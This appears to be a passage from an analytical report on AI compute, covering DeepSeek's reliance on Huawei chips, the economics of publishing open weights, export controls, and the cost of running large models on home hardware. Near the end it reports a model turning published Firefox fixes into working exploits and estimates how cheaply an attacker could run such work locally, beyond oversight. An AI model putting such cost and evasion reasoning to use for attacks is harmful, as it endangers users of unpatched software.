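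Huawei is DeepSeek's main alternative chip supplier. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that DeepSeek has good models but can't buy the compute it needs, while Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove that they work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to serve V4.1 Flash. On 1 December, it published the software along with data from two hours of normal operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, 97% of them from the cache, so the chips processed only about 2,900 new tokens per request. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that an Ascend 950DT delivered 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200, and that Chinese media calculated it was slightly ahead of the H200. The figures come from DeepSeek, which benefits if investors and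 officials believe it can manage without Nvidia.

For inference, a shortage of chips is a bigger problem than slow ones. DeepSeek could match a B200 with about three of Huawei's chips if it could get them, but some companies that ordered Huawei's 950DT in October or November won't receive it until the second half of 2027. DeepSeek also has to compete with much larger buyers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027, may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of their spending.

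The largest Chinese tech companies are also designing or funding their own chips. Alibaba has a chip company called T-Head, Tencent backs the chip maker Enflame, and ByteDance designs its own. Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have no comparable chip business. Export controls meant to hold China back may therefore concentrate compute inside China too, since the companies best able to replace Nvidia's chips were already the largest.

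The shortage has hurt them too. Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese laboratories still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next leading model on Huawei's chips from the end of 2026. Training is a harder test of the chips than inference because more than 10,000 of them may have to work together for months without serious failures. Huxiu doesn't expect the full results until 2028.

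DeepSeek is trying to become a compute holder. It raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026, its first outside investment, and about 100 billion in October, or roughly $21 billion altogether. The largest part will go to its own data centres, with a capacity measured in gigawatts, and it also plans to design an inference chip. The $21 billion is less than a tenth of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026.

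### Who earns money from an open model

A developer that publishes its weights lets companies with more chips compete with it. Suppose a developer can serve 10 trillion tokens a week and could charge $1 per million if it kept the model closed. It publishes the weights, and competition from other hosts pushes the price down to $0.30. The developer still sells all 10 trillion tokens but earns $3 million a week instead of $10 million. If customers want another 40 trillion tokens a week, other hosts earn $12 million by supplying them.

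The developer would lose much more by publishing if it had enough chips to serve everyone. With capacity for all 50 trillion tokens, it might earn $50 million a week from the closed model at the same price. After publication, it would earn at most $15 million and would have to share that with other hosts. Developers therefore lose least by publishing when they couldn't have served the extra customers anyway. DeepSeek's shortage of chips may be one reason it can publish so openly without losing much revenue.

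This gives compute holders much of the income from a model they didn't train, but developers still earn money from open models in several ways. Zhipu got 85% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own premises, with a gross margin of 59%, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Its customers supplied the hardware and paid Zhipu to make the model work, so Zhipu needed fewer chips. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* reports that Chinese developers also earn money from cloud platforms and project contracts.

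Other developers charge the hosts. Huxiu describes an arrangement where a third-party cloud runs the model and pays the developer part of the licence revenue. Moonshot sold Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, enough to fall under the export controls that China proposed in October. DeepSeek depends less on such income. It sells access directly and publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host them without paying.

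Revenues are still small. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan ($104.8 million), and its losses grew. MiniMax lost $250 million on revenue of $79 million, or about $3 for every dollar it earned. The $10 in China Innovation Watch's headline is much higher, probably because the two figures use different periods and measures of loss.

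Investors have been paying for future growth instead. Huxiu puts DeepSeek's valuation at about 75 times its annual revenue of 6.7 billion yuan. In July 2026, Zhipu was at times worth more than $127 billion, but its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Fortune (2026). Customers can easily switch between open models, so even a successful release may not give its developer a lasting advantage.

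This makes the future supply of open weights uncertain. If investors stop covering the losses, some developers may have to charge for their models or stop publishing them. If DeepSeek gets enough chips to serve its own customers, it will lose more income by giving models away. Alibaba, which already has a large cloud, kept the weights of its latest flagship model private, although the proposed export controls could also explain that decision.

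But developers also have reasons to keep publishing weights. Free weights encourage outsiders to improve the software, and they make a model popular in countries where its developer has few chips. DeepSeek's release of its software for Huawei's Ascend chips may help it in a similar way. Until that release, most companies had written their serving software for Nvidia's chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. If other companies improve the Ascend version, DeepSeek can serve more customers with the chips it has. A cloud company or chip maker may also publish models even if nobody pays for the weights, because users still have to buy the inference.

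### Governments as buyers, owners and regulators

Governments affect who profits from these chips mainly through purchasing and regulation. The US Department of Homeland Security has banned DeepSeek's models, which discourages American software companies from building them into products they hope to sell to the government. Huxiu predicts that DeepSeek will therefore lose access to many large and medium-sized American businesses. American hosts may then serve fewer Chinese models, or customers may pay more for American ones.

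Governments own few of the chips that Epoch AI can trace. Its China category covers companies based there, which doesn't imply that the state owns their compute. A government that needs a lot of inference will usually have to buy it from a hyperscaler or use its legal powers to get priority. This is relatively easy for the United States, because most of the chips are on its territory and most of the largest owners are American. A country with no large cloud company can download open weights but may still depend on foreign companies to run them for its public services.

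Export controls can also favour some chip owners over others. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if they meet reporting requirements, The Vanguard USA reports. An American hyperscaler can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. American officials may prefer this because they can supervise an American company more easily, but it reduces competition among the hosts available to customers in Southeast Asia.

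Concentrated ownership makes large-scale inference easier to regulate. The United States could cover about 71% of the world's AI compute by regulating five companies. Based on Stanford HAI's total, the remaining 29% is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or 620,000 servers with eight chips each. Only some of the owners of those servers could supply a startup that needs thousands of chips, but someone who wants to run a published model on a few harmful tasks needs one server for a few days.

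## What cheap local hardware would change

People who run a model on their own computer don't need a cloud company that could raise their rent or close their account. If suitable computers became cheap and fast, a small actor with good weights would depend much less on compute holders. By late 2026, desktop computers could run some very large models, but only slowly, and a shortage of memory chips was making the computers more expensive.

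### Why a large model is slow at home

To write one token, a computer has to read every weight that the token uses. For a single user, the speed at which it reads memory, called memory bandwidth, therefore limits how fast the model can write:

maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters reads 25 GB per token if each weight takes four bits, or half a byte. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB of memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. With the M5 Ultra chip, it reads 1.2 TB a second, so its limit is

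1,200 ÷ 25 = 48 tokens per second.

A server with eight H200s reads about 38.4 TB a second, which gives a limit of 1,536.

The model also has to fit in memory. In theory its weights take 500 GB, but four-bit files also store scaling factors that help recover the original values. The 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 takes 418 GB at four bits, according to Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026). At that rate, a trillion parameters take about 560 GB, too much for one Mac Studio. Geerling faced the same problem on an earlier generation and linked several machines with cables, as described in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. Three machines with 256 GB each could hold the model. If each reads its own part in turn, the limit stays at 48 tokens a second.

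When a computer reads a prompt, by contrast, it can process many tokens each time it reads the weights, so its arithmetic speed usually matters more than its bandwidth. Suppose the three Macs together read 500 tokens a second, which takes 50 trillion operations a second, and the server reads 40,000, which is half its rated speed. The table splits a task of 100 million tokens in the same proportions as before, with about 89 million read and 11 million written.

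| Step | Three linked Mac Studios | Server with eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 89 million tokens | 49 hours | 37 minutes |
| Writing 11 million tokens at the bandwidth limit | 64 hours | 2 hours |
| Total at the limit | 4.7 days | under 3 hours |
| Writing at a more realistic speed | 11 days (12 tokens a second) | 34 hours (92 tokens a second) |

The server's realistic speed is the fastest in SemiAnalysis's H200 comparison. It falls far short of the limit partly because the eight chips exchange results many times for every token. The Mac's realistic speed is a guess, set at a quarter of its limit based on laptop speeds in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a user-written article on Hugging Face. In that article, a 70-billion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token generated 8 to 12 tokens a second, close to its limit of about 14. The sparse model gpt-oss-120b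 generated 40 to 60, while the formula gives a limit of more than 200.

An agent would finish much sooner because it mostly re-reads text that the computer has already processed. If the proportions match those of the GitHub Copilot requests described earlier, a 100-million-token task contains only about 7 million new tokens to read and 360,000 to write. At the speeds in the first three rows, that takes about six hours. Long histories slow writing by 30% to 50% on Apple's laptops, which would raise the total to seven or eight hours. A home computer is therefore too slow for processing large amounts of new text but could finish many agent tasks overnight.

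### What a buyer could get in 2026

Smaller models need much less hardware. The next table uses a model with 27 billion parameters, all active, which takes about 15 GB at four bits. Several recent models in Alibaba's Qwen series are this size.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Writing limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | under $2,500 (August 2025) | 119 |
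| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | $5,899 | 41 |
| Dell desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about $10,000 | 18 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $11,299 | 80 |

The Mac prices come from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. The 512 GB version costs more, though estimates differ. TechRadar's *I analyzed 10 Apple Mac Studio M5 Ultra reviews* puts the most expensive configuration at just over $18,000, while Clubic's *On a testé le Mac Studio M5 Ultra à 14 000 €* predicted that the 512 GB version would cost at least about €25,000 in France.

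Independent tests show that bandwidth alone is a poor guide to how quickly a machine finishes an agent's work. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, the M5 Ultra replayed recorded agent sessions with Qwen 3.8 27B only slightly more than twice as fast as the Dell, although it has more than four times the bandwidth. Most of the work in that test was reading input, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on bandwidth. In an earlier Tom's Hardware test with a long prompt, the GB10 finished well before a Mac with an M4 Max chip, even though the Mac generated text faster.

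Chips built only for inference can avoid the bandwidth limit by storing weights on the chip, where reading them is much faster. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. The first chip from Groq, a company that designs inference hardware, held about 230 MB, so a 500 GB model would need more than 2,000 of them. That makes sense for a data centre with many customers but not for a home. A manufacturer could instead build one small model permanently into a cheap chip, but the owner would need a new chip for every new model.

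### How long frontier performance takes to reach a graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card matches the best model of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It drew one trend line through the scores of the best small open-weight models and another through the scores of the leading models, then measured the average time gap between them.

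| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's preferences between two answers) | 12.4 months |

These measures aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which measures what people prefer rather than whether an answer is correct.

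None of the four mainly tests long agent tasks, which need much more memory for the history. Epoch AI assumed a history of about 8,000 tokens, which left room for a model with 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. It estimates that at 20,000 tokens the stored results would grow from about 6.6 to 15 GiB, and by the same calculation the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. An agent with a history of 98,000 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's December data, would need a model that stores its history more compactly.

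By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer version of the consumer estimate. Its more recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which don't fit on a graphics card. These models have lagged closed models by four months in general capability since January 2026 and by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Small models appear to have kept improving. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, which has almost 28 times as many parameters. A single composite score doesn't show that the small model could match GLM-5.2 in a long cyberattack.

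### What makes local inference cheaper

The time a single user waits for a model to write its output is at least

W × A × p ÷ B,

where W is the number of tokens written, A the number of active parameters, p the bytes per parameter and B the bandwidth. Sparse models, such as those with a mixture of experts, reduce A. They suit desktop computers, which often have plenty of memory but read it slowly.

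Lower precision reduces p. Some people run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on laptops with 128 GB of memory. They use about two bits for each weight in most of its experts and eight bits for the more sensitive parts. The file is 80.8 GB, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter. At that rate, our trillion-parameter model would take about 285 GB and fit on one 512 GB Mac Studio, although its answers would probably be worse.

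The Hugging Face article tracked the best open-weight model that could run at five or more tokens a second on Apple's most expensive laptop. The best model's index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB and its bandwidth rose by only about half, so most of the improvement came from better models. These scores are for full-precision versions, but the article estimates that a four-bit copy usually scores one to three points lower and that DeepSeek's two-bit copy loses slightly more.

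Distillation helps developers put more ability into a small model, but a smaller model may need more tokens to reach an answer. Tunguz explains that small models store fewer facts and therefore have to reason more. Our 27-billion-parameter example reads 15 GB per token, compared with 25 GB for the trillion-parameter one. If the smaller model needs more than 1.7 times as many tokens, it takes longer to answer on the same machine.

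Growing token budgets also work against local users. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, and that of other models 2.2-fold. If a task that takes the three Macs 4.7 days grew fivefold and nothing else changed, it would take 24 days. One person, Tunguz (2026), used 84 million tokens on research, writing and agents in a single day in February 2026. Without reusing earlier text, the three Macs could process about 21 million tokens a day, roughly his daily average at the time.

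### The memory shortage

The shortage of memory chips has made desktop AI machines more expensive and sometimes impossible to buy. MacRumors (2026) reported that in March 2026 Apple stopped offering 512 GB of memory on the previous Mac Studio and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. By the time Tom's Hardware reviewed an older Mac Studio, the largest version on sale had only 96 GB. The new models brought back the larger options in the autumn, but buyers had to wait 13 to 15 weeks.

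The new 256 GB Mac Studio reads memory about 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, but its price rose by just over half, from $7,499 to $11,299, so each dollar buys slightly less bandwidth than before. Engadget attributes most of the price increase to memory prices and Apple's markups.

Data centres and home computers compete for the same manufacturing capacity. Memory makers have moved production towards high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators, which earns them more than the ordinary memory in PCs. In March 2026, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (Tom's Hardware) reported that silicon wafer supply was more than 20% below demand. The research firm Gartner expected the combined price of memory and storage chips to rise 130% by the end of the year.

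Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030 (Eastmoney, 2026, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*). In October, his company said customers had already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). These agreements favour large buyers, because someone who wants one computer can't reserve part of a factory's output two years ahead.

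SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so its forecast isn't neutral. Its shares had fallen by just over 50% from their peak earlier in the year, as investors worried that AI spending would slow. If spending did slow, factories could make more memory for PCs, and a glut of memory chips might make home inference cheap much sooner than 2030.

### Whether local hardware narrows the gap

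The shortage raises costs for data centres too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May 2026 that memory made up nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips. Cheaper memory benefits large companies as well as small actors. If both pay the same price per task, a company with 1,000 times the budget can still do 1,000 times as many tasks.

Most improvements that help home users also help data centres. A hyperscaler can run the same sparse, low-precision or distilled models and process many customers' requests in the same batch. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, each unit of the world's computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Desktop buyers saw no such improvement in bandwidth per dollar.

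Owning hardware can still help a small actor avoid high rents. Three Mac Studios cost about $34,000. Running continuously for three years at the speeds in the first table, they could finish about 230 tasks of 100 million tokens, at $147 each before electricity. The same task costs $344 on rented H200s and about $61 for a company that owns H200s. The small actor's cost per task would therefore fall from 5.6 times the large owner's to 2.4 times. But if the Macs reached only half the assumed speeds, each task would cost about $294, and most of the saving would disappear.

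Someone with one task has no financial reason to buy three computers. For an agent that re-reads most of its text, even regular use may not save much. If each task takes eight hours and the machines run 40 hours a week for three years, each task would cost about $43, close to the $46 AISI estimated for GLM-5.2 through a hosting company. Running the machines continuously over the same period would lower the cost to about $10 per task.

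Local hardware makes the most difference to people who can't use a cloud service at any price, such as thieves with stolen weights, customers that hosts have banned, or journalists who can't risk sending their sources' documents to another company. Getting even one slow machine could matter much more to them than their share of the world's compute.

### When the absolute level of capability matters

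A company competing for customers cares how its AI compares with its rivals' AI. If they can all afford 10 times as much inference, none necessarily gains an advantage. But a researcher who needs to analyse a private database benefits as soon as the model can do the work, even if a large company can do it thousands of times faster.

The same is true of some attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Giving Google more chips doesn't make an attacker who can do this less dangerous, unless Google or someone else uses them to protect Firefox users.

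Speed still matters because each attack loses much of its value once users install the update. At $3.44 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about 290 million tokens. At the assumed Mac speeds, a model like our trillion-parameter example would take two weeks to process them as new text, but about a day if it re-read as much as a typical agent does. Faster delivery of updates could therefore defeat a slow local attacker, while a rented server would give the attacker more time.

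So far, there is little sign that more capable AI has increased everyday cybercrime. In polls from June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Those polls might not reveal attacks on companies or a small number of serious attacks.

### Running a model without supervision

A cloud company can see who rents its machines and for how long, and a company that sells tokens can also inspect the requests. Nobody else sees the requests to a local model, and the user can disconnect the computer from the internet once the weights are on it. The sale of the computer leaves a record, but people can use the same machine to edit films, so the record doesn't show whether the buyer runs a model. The American rule on remote access applies only to large data centres, not home users.

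Authorities can still act at other points, without inspecting what people do on their own computers. Developers can leave some skills out of a model before they publish it. Companies that sell dangerous biological materials can check their customers, and the owners of computer networks can watch for attacks whatever hardware the attacker uses.

Large projects would also remain easier to notice. A thousand agents that each process a million tokens an hour would need about 80 sets of three Mac Studios if they re-read most of their text, or about 1,100 sets if they didn't. The hardware would cost between $2.7 million and $39 million, and the buyer would have to find hundreds or thousands of machines during a shortage. Governments could therefore still monitor very large uses, such as mass surveillance, through chip sales and data centres, even after they could no longer track small ones.

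Epoch AI's lag estimates suggest that defenders may have less than a year from when a capability first appears in a leading model to when it appears in one that can run on a graphics card. They may have longer for skills that require an agent to keep track of a long task, since those demand more of a small model and its memory.
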